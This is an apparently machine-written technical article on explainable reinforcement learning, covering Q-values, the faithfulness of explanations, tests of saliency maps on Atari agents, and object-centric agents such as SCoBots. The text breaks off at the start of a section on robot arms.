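# What a reinforcement learning agent must represent in order to explain its actions

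## How an agent chooses an action, and what an explanation of the choice must contain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the next observation. Over a very large number of steps, it learns which actions bring the most reward overall. People have built such agents for board games, video games, self-driving cars, robots and health care.

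Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose good actions but not to explain them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, surprised the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in their second game. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021), the DeepMind researcher David Silver had no idea why the program had chosen the move until he went through its calculations. Most people who deal with such an agent cannot inspect its calculations. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain the agent's actions to them, and the explanations they can give depend heavily on the form in which the agent holds information when it acts.

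### From reward to action

The standard formal description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after an action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The agent's observation, which is what it receives at one step, often contains less. For example, one still frame of a tennis-like video game does not show which way the ball is moving, so programmers usually supply several frames at once. The usual formulas treat the observation as the full state.

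The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition in a form equivalent to this:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

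Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, also obey the Bellman optimality equation, which links each state s to the state s′ that follows it:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

In a toy ball game, winning a point brings +1, losing one brings −1, and γ is 0.9. If the agent moves its paddle up, it gets no reward now, none at the next step and +1 at the step after, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it moves down, it misses the ball and loses a point at the next step, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The agent moves up because that action has the higher Q-value. The second formula gives the same value for moving up, using only the immediate reward and the best Q-value at the next step. Once the paddle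 has moved up, the point is one step away, so the best available Q-value is 0.9, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If moving up instead gave an 81 per cent chance of an immediate point and otherwise nothing, its Q-value would still be 0.81, even though a gamble on an immediate point is a different reason for moving up than a certain point two steps away. Learning does not preserve the difference either. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate for each state and action. After every step, it shifts that estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If the shift is a tenth of the gap, an estimate of 0.50 with a target of 0.81 becomes 0.531, and the new estimate contains no record of the event that changed it.

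A table of estimates is practical only for small problems. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network. For Atari video games, the standard input is the last four frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which gives 28,224 brightness values. The network passes these through layers of arithmetic and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the layers' parameters until the Q-values are right. No parameter has to stand for "ball" or "paddle", and according to Qing and colleagues it is intractable to explain each parameter and scale that up to the whole network. A second family of methods trains the policy directly, so that the network outputs a probability for each action, but its inner layers are just as hard to interpret.

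The lack of readable parts matters most when the agent plays badly. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) points out that without an explicit list of objects between the pixels and the action, nobody can check whether the agent missed an object, mistook it for another, or detected everything correctly and reasoned badly.

### The questions inside "why"

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology. His first conclusion was that people usually ask why one event happened rather than another, and often leave the alternative unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it, and each version has its own answer. Likewise, when an agent moves its paddle up, "why did it act?" can mean at least four questions, which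 require different information.

An explanation of what mattered in the observation must divide the observation into parts that a person recognises and give evidence of what happens to the action when one of those parts changes. The best-known attempt at this is a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the observation that most affect the agent's output.

A user may also ask why the agent took this action and not another. Q-values show only which action the agent rated higher, 0.81 against −0.9. A counterfactual explanation gives a fuller answer by identifying the smallest change to the situation that would have made the agent choose the alternative. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) matched four families of explanation method to the questions users ask, and found that only counterfactual explanations qualified for "why not?"

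A person may also ask what the agent expected to happen. To answer, the explainer needs the future states that the agent's learning relied on, and this information is lost when discounted rewards are added into a single sum. Dazeley and colleagues see this as where reinforcement learning differs from ordinary classification. A classifier handles each input separately, whereas an agent's action partly determines what it observes next, so its reasons can involve states several steps ahead.

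An explanation must also give the goal the action served. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?": planets are round because of physics, and ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them so. Users may need an answer to "what for?" even when an agent has one preset goal, although Dazeley and colleagues argue that they already know such a goal or can infer it from watching. Kim and colleagues trained three agents on the same open-world game, Crafter, with different rewards. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one was penalised for attacking monsters. A user who knows Crafter well but has not seen the reward could easily misread any of them. Answering "what for?" requires knowing both the reward the agent trained on and how it behaves when rival goals call for different actions, because it may have learned something other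 than what its designers meant to reward.

### One screen in six forms

The number of these questions an explainer can answer depends on the representation, the form in which the agent holds information about the observation when it chooses an action. Six forms recur in the research. The table describes one screen of Pong, the Atari table tennis game, in each form. The positions are invented, and heights are measured down from the top of the screen.

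| Form | The screen | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 28,224 brightness values | Where on the screen a change would alter the action |
| Objects | Ball at (120, 70), moving 4 right and 2 up per step; own paddle at (140, 90); opponent's paddle at (16, 75); two scores | Which thing mattered |
| Relations | Own paddle 20 lower than the ball; ball 20 short of the paddle | Why up rather than down |
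| Named concepts | "Ball approaching": true. "Paddle in the ball's path": false | The same, in a player's words |
| Expected outcomes | After "up": ball returned, then perhaps a point. After "down": ball missed, point lost | What the agent expected |
| Causal graph | Paddle height → contact with ball → direction of ball → point | How the action served the goal |

Pixels contain everything on the screen but are poor material for an explanation. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) give two reasons for not using raw features in complex games. Features stored as images or maps are mostly empty space, and even features with clear meanings, such as the joints of a simulated humanoid, can be too numerous for a person to take in. Their test game, MicroRTS, is a small strategy game whose state is a 16 by 16 grid with 27 features per cell, or 6,912 values. They replaced these values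 with counts that experts had nominated, such as the number of enemy barracks.

Experts have to choose the vocabulary for that replacement, and an explanation can't include anything they leave out. A description supplied by an outsider may also fail to match what the agent computes. Zhang and colleagues estimate their causal graph from recordings of the agent's games, so an arrow in it represents a dependence between features of play, and the agent's network may not compute anything corresponding to that arrow. If an agent chose its action from pixels, the other five rows of the table may still misdescribe the agent, even though they describe the game accurately.

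### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

An explanation can therefore fail by being unfaithful or by being incomprehensible. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what actually produced the action. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) defines comprehensibility as the degree to which a person can understand the explanation. A printout of every multiplication the network carried out to choose "up" would be perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could understand it.

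The opposite failure, an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the agent, is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues give an example from Crafter in which a language model generates the explanation that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. To test this, one can delete the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If it still makes the pickaxe, the explanation was wrong about this agent, even if it is sensible advice for playing Crafter. Deliberately changing one thing to see whether the action changes is called an intervention.

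Kim and colleagues scored explanations by testing predictions based on them. For each explanation, a second language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do after a given edit to the state, and the researchers ran the agent on the edited states. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that came true, not the share of the explanation's statements that are true. Across 41 scenarios, explanations from a language model on its own scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking the model to reflect on its draft raised faithfulness only to 0.18, while checking each claim against the agent by intervention before giving the explanation to the user raised it to 0.46. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than an ambitious one.

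Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone able to do so would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which outputs to trust, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached them.

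Agreement in behaviour is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Many researchers measure fidelity, a near-synonym of faithfulness, by how closely a readable copy reproduces the original agent's choices. But two players who watch different things can make the same moves as long as those things occur together. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually test explanations of deep agents by removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. They expect little change when they remove the other features. None of these measures is final, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem for language models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend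 asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task and which inputs, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the agent to be read

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to an agent that was not built to explain itself. Examples include saliency maps and distillation, in which researchers train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the network's choices. The original agent keeps its skill, but the explanation and the action come from different computations, so researchers always need to check that they agree.

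The alternative is an agent whose policy is itself readable, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, a short program or an equation. Another design of this kind is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works on policies that are readable by their form and 34 on readable copies of opaque policies.

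Making an agent readable can reduce the reward it earns, and does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence. Researchers made this claim about attention, a component of language models that weights the words of the input, until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasons. The form of the input also matters, because a decision tree that branches on the brightness of individual pixels is formally transparent but does not help a player understand the agent's choice.

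### Atari games as a test bed

Many of the experiments in this field use games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Marc Bellemare and colleagues packaged them for research in 2013 as the Arcade Learning Environment, which became the most common test bed in reinforcement learning. The games are hard for different reasons. Rewards are rare in *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, while in *Skiing* it is difficult to tell which action earned them. The games are useful for work on explanation because a reader can look at the screen and form an opinion about why a player would make a particular move. The games also contain many shortcuts, which are features that predict the right action during training but are not the reason it is right.

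OCAtari, software by Delfosse and colleagues, runs these games and supplies both the pixels and an object-centric representation, which lists each object's category, position, size and colour. For Pong, the list contains the ball, the two paddles and the two scores. One version of the software finds objects on the screen by their colours, and the other reads them from the console's 128 bytes of memory. To decode the memory, the team had people and programs play while the colour method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that varied with an object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what changed on the screen.

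Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than analysing the image. On seven games, its lists matched those of the colour method with an average score of 94 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious objects. Two neural networks that had to discover the objects for themselves scored 77 and 31 per cent. The lists can lack information that an explanation needs. The memory of *Ms. Pac-Man* contains no description of the maze, so an explanation built on the list alone could not include "there was a wall in the way" as a reason. The lists can also include too much, because the memory method keeps track of objects while they blink or pass behind others. An explanation might therefore refer to something the player could not see at that moment.

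Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on the object positions from the last two frames, in eight games, and these agents did at least as well as those that learned from pixels. Each input now had a name, but the rule that turned positions into actions was still a neural network, with two layers of 64 units, and the reasons for its choices were no easier to find than before.

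## Saliency maps of Atari agents, tested by changing the game

The usual explanation for agents that learn from pixels is a saliency map. Early maps used the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They were hard to read, partly because the changes that affect the output most are often ones no game would ever display. Later methods blur or hide part of the screen and run the network again, so each map records the effects of many small interventions on the image. To test whether such a map supports a claim about the agent, researchers had to change the game itself.

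### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps of agents whose network had two kinds of output, one from an actor and one from a critic. The actor produced a number for each action, and a larger number made the action more probable. The critic estimated the situation's value, the total discounted reward the agent could expect from then on. The network also carried a memory from frame to frame.

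To map one frame, their program ran the network on the frame as it stood and noted the actor's numbers. It then blurred a small round patch, left the rest of the frame and all earlier frames alone, and ran the network again. The score of the patch centred on point (i, j) at time t is half the sum of the squared changes:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left(z_a-z'_a\right)^2$$

Here $z_a$ and $z'_a$ are the actor's outputs for action a on the original and blurred frames. The program repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame, for a total of 256 patches. It then enlarged the grid of scores to screen size and laid it over the picture as a colour. It made a second map in the same way from the critic's estimate.

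Suppose an agent's outputs are 2.0 for up, 0.5 for staying put and −1.0 for down, and that blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.7 and −0.6. The changes are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.4, and the patch's score is half the sum of their squares, or 0.42. If blurring another patch changes only the output for up, by 0.1, that patch scores 0.005. The saliency map will therefore highlight the ball but not the other patch, even though the agent still prefers to move up in both cases. The score measures how much the outputs changed, so a patch can score highly without changing the action.

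The team blurred patches rather than covering them with a grey square, because a square adds a new colour and new edges that the network may react to. Blurring the ball mainly makes its position less certain.

To test the maps against a known answer, the researchers added a hint to the game screen. They coded a strong player's preferred action as bright pixels at the top of the frame and trained some agents to copy that player while seeing the hint. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. All the agents matched or beat human scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps distinguished the two groups in all three games. The researchers also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching plain video, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent, compared with 58.1 per cent when saliency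 maps were added. This is good evidence that a map can expose reliance on a cue that has its own part of the screen. The objects in a normal game are harder to separate, because the same few pixels can matter for several reasons.

### From patches to objects, and from all actions to one

A patch of pixels is an awkward unit for a reader who thinks in ghosts and pellets. In 2018 Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, replaced it with a whole object. Their program compared the screen with stored pictures of each object, painted over one object at a time in the background colour, and recorded the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

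$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

The state $s_o$ is the screen without object o. The value of w is positive if the object raises the value of the action, as food ahead does, and negative if the object lowers it, as a ghost in the way does. The map therefore shows the sign of each object's effect, which the squared score of Greydanus and colleagues loses.

Forty people then tried to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move, half from screenshots and half from object saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one scene, though, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that she would keep moving down towards the pellets. The maps showed which objects mattered but made it hard to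 tell what they were, and they left out the walls.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that both methods highlight things that have little to do with the action being explained. In their chess example, a white bishop traps two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of nearly every move, so both methods highlight it. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out such effects in two steps.

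SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much of its share the chosen action $\hat a$ loses after the change from s to s′:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero, which takes care of the queen. The second step sets the chosen action aside and measures how far the shares of the remaining actions shift among themselves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. SARFA turns it into a similarity K and combines the two parts as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

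$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

An invented game shows how the three scores differ. The agent's Q-values are 2 for up, 1 for staying and 0 for down, so it moves up. The table gives the Q-values after hiding each of three things. The squared score here is computed from the Q-values.

| Hidden | Up, stay, down | Squared change | Change in Q of "up" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
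| The displayed score | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The ball | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| A hazard below | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

For the ball, the share of "up" falls from 0.665 to 0.212 and the ratio between the other two actions stays the same, so S = 2 × 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62. The displayed score is no longer salient, as intended.

The hazard is a harder case. Hiding it makes the agent go down, so it is a good answer to "why up and not down?" Hiding it does not change the Q-value of "up", so a measure based on that change misses it. SARFA gives it some saliency but lowers the score because hiding it affects a different action. Puri and colleagues intended this, since they considered a pawn irrelevant if removing it only improves a different move. But for someone asking a contrastive question, such as why the agent did not make that other move, the pawn may be the reason.

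In the SARFA paper's test, 40 chess players solved 72 per cent of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57 per cent with no map and 41 per cent with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. The paper contradicts itself on object saliency, giving 25 per cent in its table but describing those maps in its text as marginally better than nothing. The moves came from Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than the participants, so a map that highlights the key pieces is a useful hint whether or not it reflects how Stockfish found the move. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests SARFA with a different task, in which users work out what an agent is trying to do.

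### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, then score quickly as the ball bounces around above it. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's saliency map highlighted the tunnel until it was finished, and described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. Every claim treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were backed by any further experiment. Some could hardly be tested, such as the remark that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

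To make the claims testable, they rewrote them in a fixed form: certain things are salient, therefore the agent has learned to recognise a certain situation, and this results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a half-finished tunnel, and so it steers the ball there. If that is right, moving the tunnel should also move the bright spot on the saliency map.

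To test this, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can edit the objects directly and have the game redraw the screen. Blurring pixels cannot test it, because a blur produces an image the game would never draw and leaves the wall where it was. For each edited situation, they made gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

Shifting the bricks sideways in Breakout made the tunnel less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, but salience still did not follow the tunnel when the ball and paddle were also moved to the far left. The tunnel's salience depended on its position, so the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels did not hold.

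Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, supplied the other two tests. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned different rewards under each change and did markedly worse with resets and random numbers, usually because it died early. Yet the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ran from 0.04 to 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these four correlations insignificant, although the appendix gives very small p-values for three. They are weak in either case.)

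This result supports the maps more than the paper's summary implies. The score did affect how the agent played, so the map correctly marked it. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death, and it didn't show how the agent used the score.

The last claim was that enemies are more salient when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 recorded frames, object saliency showed no consistent link with distance. The blur method showed a modest negative correlation, between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies tended to be more salient. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the link stayed statistically significant for only one of the five. For another, the trend was reversed but not significant.

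None of the three claims held as stated. The sample is small, covering two games and one type of agent, and the researchers chose the claims themselves. The tests also test what people infer from a map more than the map itself. For example, a Breakout agent that had only ever dug tunnels on one side might respond only to that side. Its map would then be accurate, even though a reader who generalised from it would be wrong.

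### Checking the maps against the network

Other tests don't involve human readers. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods, including SARFA and the blur method, on Deep Q-Network agents, using 1,000 states from each of four games.

They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer backwards, and drew a new map after each step. A map that explains a trained network should change drastically when the training is removed, and most did. However, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues gave similar maps after the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Blacking out the patches instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions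 together, did help, which supports the complaint that Puri and colleagues had made based on examples.

Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the trained weights. To test whether it marks the right pixels, Huber and colleagues hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should rise early. The more usual test deletes the marked pixels, but they thought that was too similar to how the maps are made. They measured both the action's Q-value and its advantage, which is how much the Q-value exceeds the overall value of the situation. They ran every test twice, once hiding the screen with black and once with random noise.

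No method did well in every test. In Ms. Pac-Man, when the test hid pixels with black, SARFA scored 1.70 for the advantage, against 0.15 for the blur method and 0.06 for a map of random numbers. When the test hid pixels with noise, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the random map at −0.22. When the team made SARFA's maps with noise too, its score on the noise test rose to 1.12, but it lost its lead on the black test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods, as first configured, on the advantage with noise, though by margins far smaller than the spread between states. Scores on such a test depend heavily on whether the saliency method and the test hide pixels in the same way.

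Newer results have not settled the matter. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported both deletion and insertion scores. On Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA ranked second of six methods on deletion but second to last on insertion, although both tests scored the same maps. The team's own method, VisionMask, scored best in 11 of the 12 comparisons across six environments. It is a separate network that learns to mark regions from which the agent would still choose the same action. This training closely resembles the insertion test, which makes the result less surprising, although marking regions sufficient for the action is a reasonable aim. The same problem occurs in image analysis, where *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the altered regions and the choice of replacement among the decisions that affect the scores.

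Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has independent knowledge of a deep network's true reasons. They rebuilt the Atari console as differentiable software that reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, down to each byte of memory and each pixel. A researcher can now ask a gradient method which part of the machine produced a given pixel and compare its answer with the known wiring. This comparison works only for the console, because the true reasons of an agent's learned network are still unknown.

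### What a bright patch leaves out

Even a saliency map that passed every test would show only which parts of the screen affect the agent's action. For example, two hypothetical agents might play a paddle game on a screen 84 pixels high. One moves up whenever the ball is higher than its paddle. The other moves up when the ball is in the top half of the screen and its paddle is in the bottom half. When the ball is 20 pixels from the top and the paddle is 50, both agents move up, and blurring either object affects both agents, so their maps would mark the same two objects. If both objects start 15 pixels higher, the first agent still moves up because the ball is still above the paddle, but the second does not because its paddle is now in the top half. The maps don't show that the first agent compares the two heights while the second checks each against a fixed line, but changing the game does.

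Object saliency would not help here, because it would identify the ball and the paddle but not the relation between them. Speed is just as hard to recover. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so their method could not show what the network had already stored in its memory. In Pong, their map barely marked the ball as it approached the paddle, and they could only conjecture that its path was too predictable to need watching.

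An agent can also act because something is absent. If a player moves into a corridor because no ghost is there, the evidence is an empty stretch of black pixels. Blurring uniform black leaves it unchanged, so the score is zero however much the emptiness mattered. Blurring can also miss redundant cues. If the network can get the same information from two places, blurring either one alone may change little. Zuo and colleagues similarly criticise the older methods for altering one local area at a time and missing the joint effect of several.

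### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that satisfying explanations would take many techniques, and Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend the maps for exploration. The best case for the maps comes from some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly. Their maps marked the corridors but neither the ghosts nor Ms. Pac-Man herself, so Greydanus and colleagues examined the rewards and found that the agents received no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. That finding holds whether or not the maps were faithful, but without the maps they might not have looked.

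Others use the maps as measurements. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier researchers found that agents' maps became more similar to records of where human players look as training progressed, and that this accompanied better play. The paper tries to make such tracking systematic. Averaging maps over many frames removes some of the noise in single maps, but it would not remove a bias built into the method, such as one caused by the choice of what replaces hidden pixels.

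Researchers who use a saliency map to form hypotheses must also do the work of testing them. Atrey and colleagues could move a tunnel because Toybox stores the bricks, ball and paddle as separate objects whose positions researchers can edit. With only the image, they would have had to cut and paste pixels by hand, which they considered possible but tedious.

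## Agents that must find the objects themselves

OCAtari can list a game's objects because it reads their positions from the Atari console's memory. A robot with a camera can't do this, and neither can a program playing a game whose memory nobody has decoded. These agents must learn to identify objects from pixels, usually without labelled examples, and they will make mistakes. The mistakes lower the agent's reward and also appear in its explanations.

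### Slots that compete for the picture

Most object-finding networks are autoencoders, which compress an image into a small set of numbers and then try to redraw the image from them. Designers divide the compressed version into separate parts, called slots, and hope that training will make each slot represent one object. In 2020 Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention, which many later systems use to fill the slots.

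The network first turns the image into a grid of locations, each with a list of numbers $v_i$ that describes what is there. The slots start with random values. For every location i and slot j, the network computes a match score $m_{ij}$ and turns the scores into shares $A_{ij}$. It then averages the descriptions, using the shares as weights:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{m_{il}}},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

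The sum in the denominator of the first fraction runs over the slots, so each location divides one unit of attention among them. The network uses the average $u_j$ to update slot j and repeats the calculation a few times. Suppose a location on the ball scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A gets 0.88 of the location's attention, so its update draws it towards the ball. If the gap in scores grows to 4 in the next round, slot A's share rises to 0.98.

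The second half of the network redraws the frame. In the version that Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe, each slot k produces its own small picture $\hat o^k$ and a mask $M^k$ that marks where the picture belongs. One further picture holds the unchanging background. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the redrawn frame is the weighted sum (⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel):

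$$\hat o=\sum_{k}M^k\odot\hat o^k+M_{BG}\odot\hat o_{BG}$$

Training makes the redrawn frame resemble the real one, without specifying what an object is. Slots tend to represent objects because the pixels of one object look and move alike, so a single slot can describe them compactly, but this is not guaranteed.

Someone also has to choose the number of slots in advance. Because the slots start at random, their order can change, so slot 2 may hold the ball in one frame and a paddle in the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) deals with this by starting each frame's slots from the values they had in the previous frame. Nishimoto and Matsubara let the order vary and rearrange the slots afterwards to match their model's predictions.

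### SCoBots from raw frames

SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents) take a list of objects, compute relations between them, such as distances, and use those relations to choose an action. The original SCoBots took their lists from OCAtari. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents the first version that starts from pixels.

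They used an object finder called SPACE instead of slot attention. SPACE lays a 16 by 16 grid over the frame, and for each cell it can output a box around an object and a code for the object's appearance. SPACE also learns by redrawing the frame, and the team added two training goals. One uses movement between frames to improve the boxes. The other makes an object's codes similar in consecutive frames and keeps the codes of different objects apart.

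A clustering program then sorts the appearance codes into classes, and a tracker links each object to the nearest one in the previous frame. The team told the clustering program how many classes each game has. Neither step can name the classes, so the team took names such as "ball" from OCAtari's labels.

Each kind of detection error affects the agent's reasons differently. For example, the finder may split one object into two. The relation step has a fixed number of slots for each class, fills them with the objects nearest the player, and discards the rest. If the finder splits a nearby tree in *Skiing*, the second half can take the slot that a real tree further down the slope would have filled. The real tree is then missing from the agent's input, so no explanation built on that input can mention it.

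Merging objects causes a different error. If two boxers in a clinch are detected as one object, the opponent is missing from the object list, and the program enters zero for every relation that involves it. Zero is also a possible distance, so an explanation could read "it punched because the opponent was at distance zero." That explanation would be faithful, because the zero did enter the decision, but false about the fight. A test of faithfulness would not catch this error, but a person comparing the object list with the screen could.

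The tracker can also confuse one object with another between frames. Speed is the change in an object's position from one frame to the next, so if the tracker swaps two boxers at pixels 60 and 80, each seems to have jumped 20 pixels in one step. The agent's retreat might then be explained as a response to a charge that never happened. Grandien and colleagues expect wrong values for a single frame when two objects cross, and more serious trouble when they overlap for several frames.

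In *Skiing*, the main problem was labelling the objects. On average, the system found and correctly labelled only about four of every five, and it labelled many trees as the player. The team trained policies only for *Pong* and *Boxing*, because the reward in *Skiing* comes too late for standard methods to learn from. The table shows average scores in the best settings with discovered objects. "Rules" are if-then rules that the program ECLAIRE extracted from the trained network.

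| Agent | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from OCAtari | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, discovered objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from OCAtari | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, discovered objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Network, pixels only | 16.4 | 90.3 |

With discovered objects, the agent performed slightly worse in Pong and much worse in Boxing. The detection scores would have led one to expect the opposite, since the finder was slightly more accurate in Boxing and often missed the ball in Pong. One possible reason is that the boxers spend much of the fight close together, where the tracker is weakest, and the detection scores did not cover the tracker. Grandien and colleagues blame errors that build up from one step to the next. They trained each network only once and tested it on five episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

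The rules were more fragile than the table suggests. The Pong agent used a short list of relations that people had picked as relevant to the game. With the full list, the network still scored 16.8, but the rules extracted from it scored −7.6. The rules were also hard to read because there were many of them and their conditions were long. Several rules recommending different actions could apply to the same situation, and the program then followed the one with the highest confidence, so a user couldn't tell from any single rule what the agent would do.

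### Robot arms and the moment of contact

Pong and Boxing have only a few flat objects. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) tests object discovery on a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube from a table. The paper's system, DLPWM, is a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action so that the policy can train on predicted sequences. The paper compares DLPWM with DreamerV3, a leading world model that compresses the whole scene into one description.

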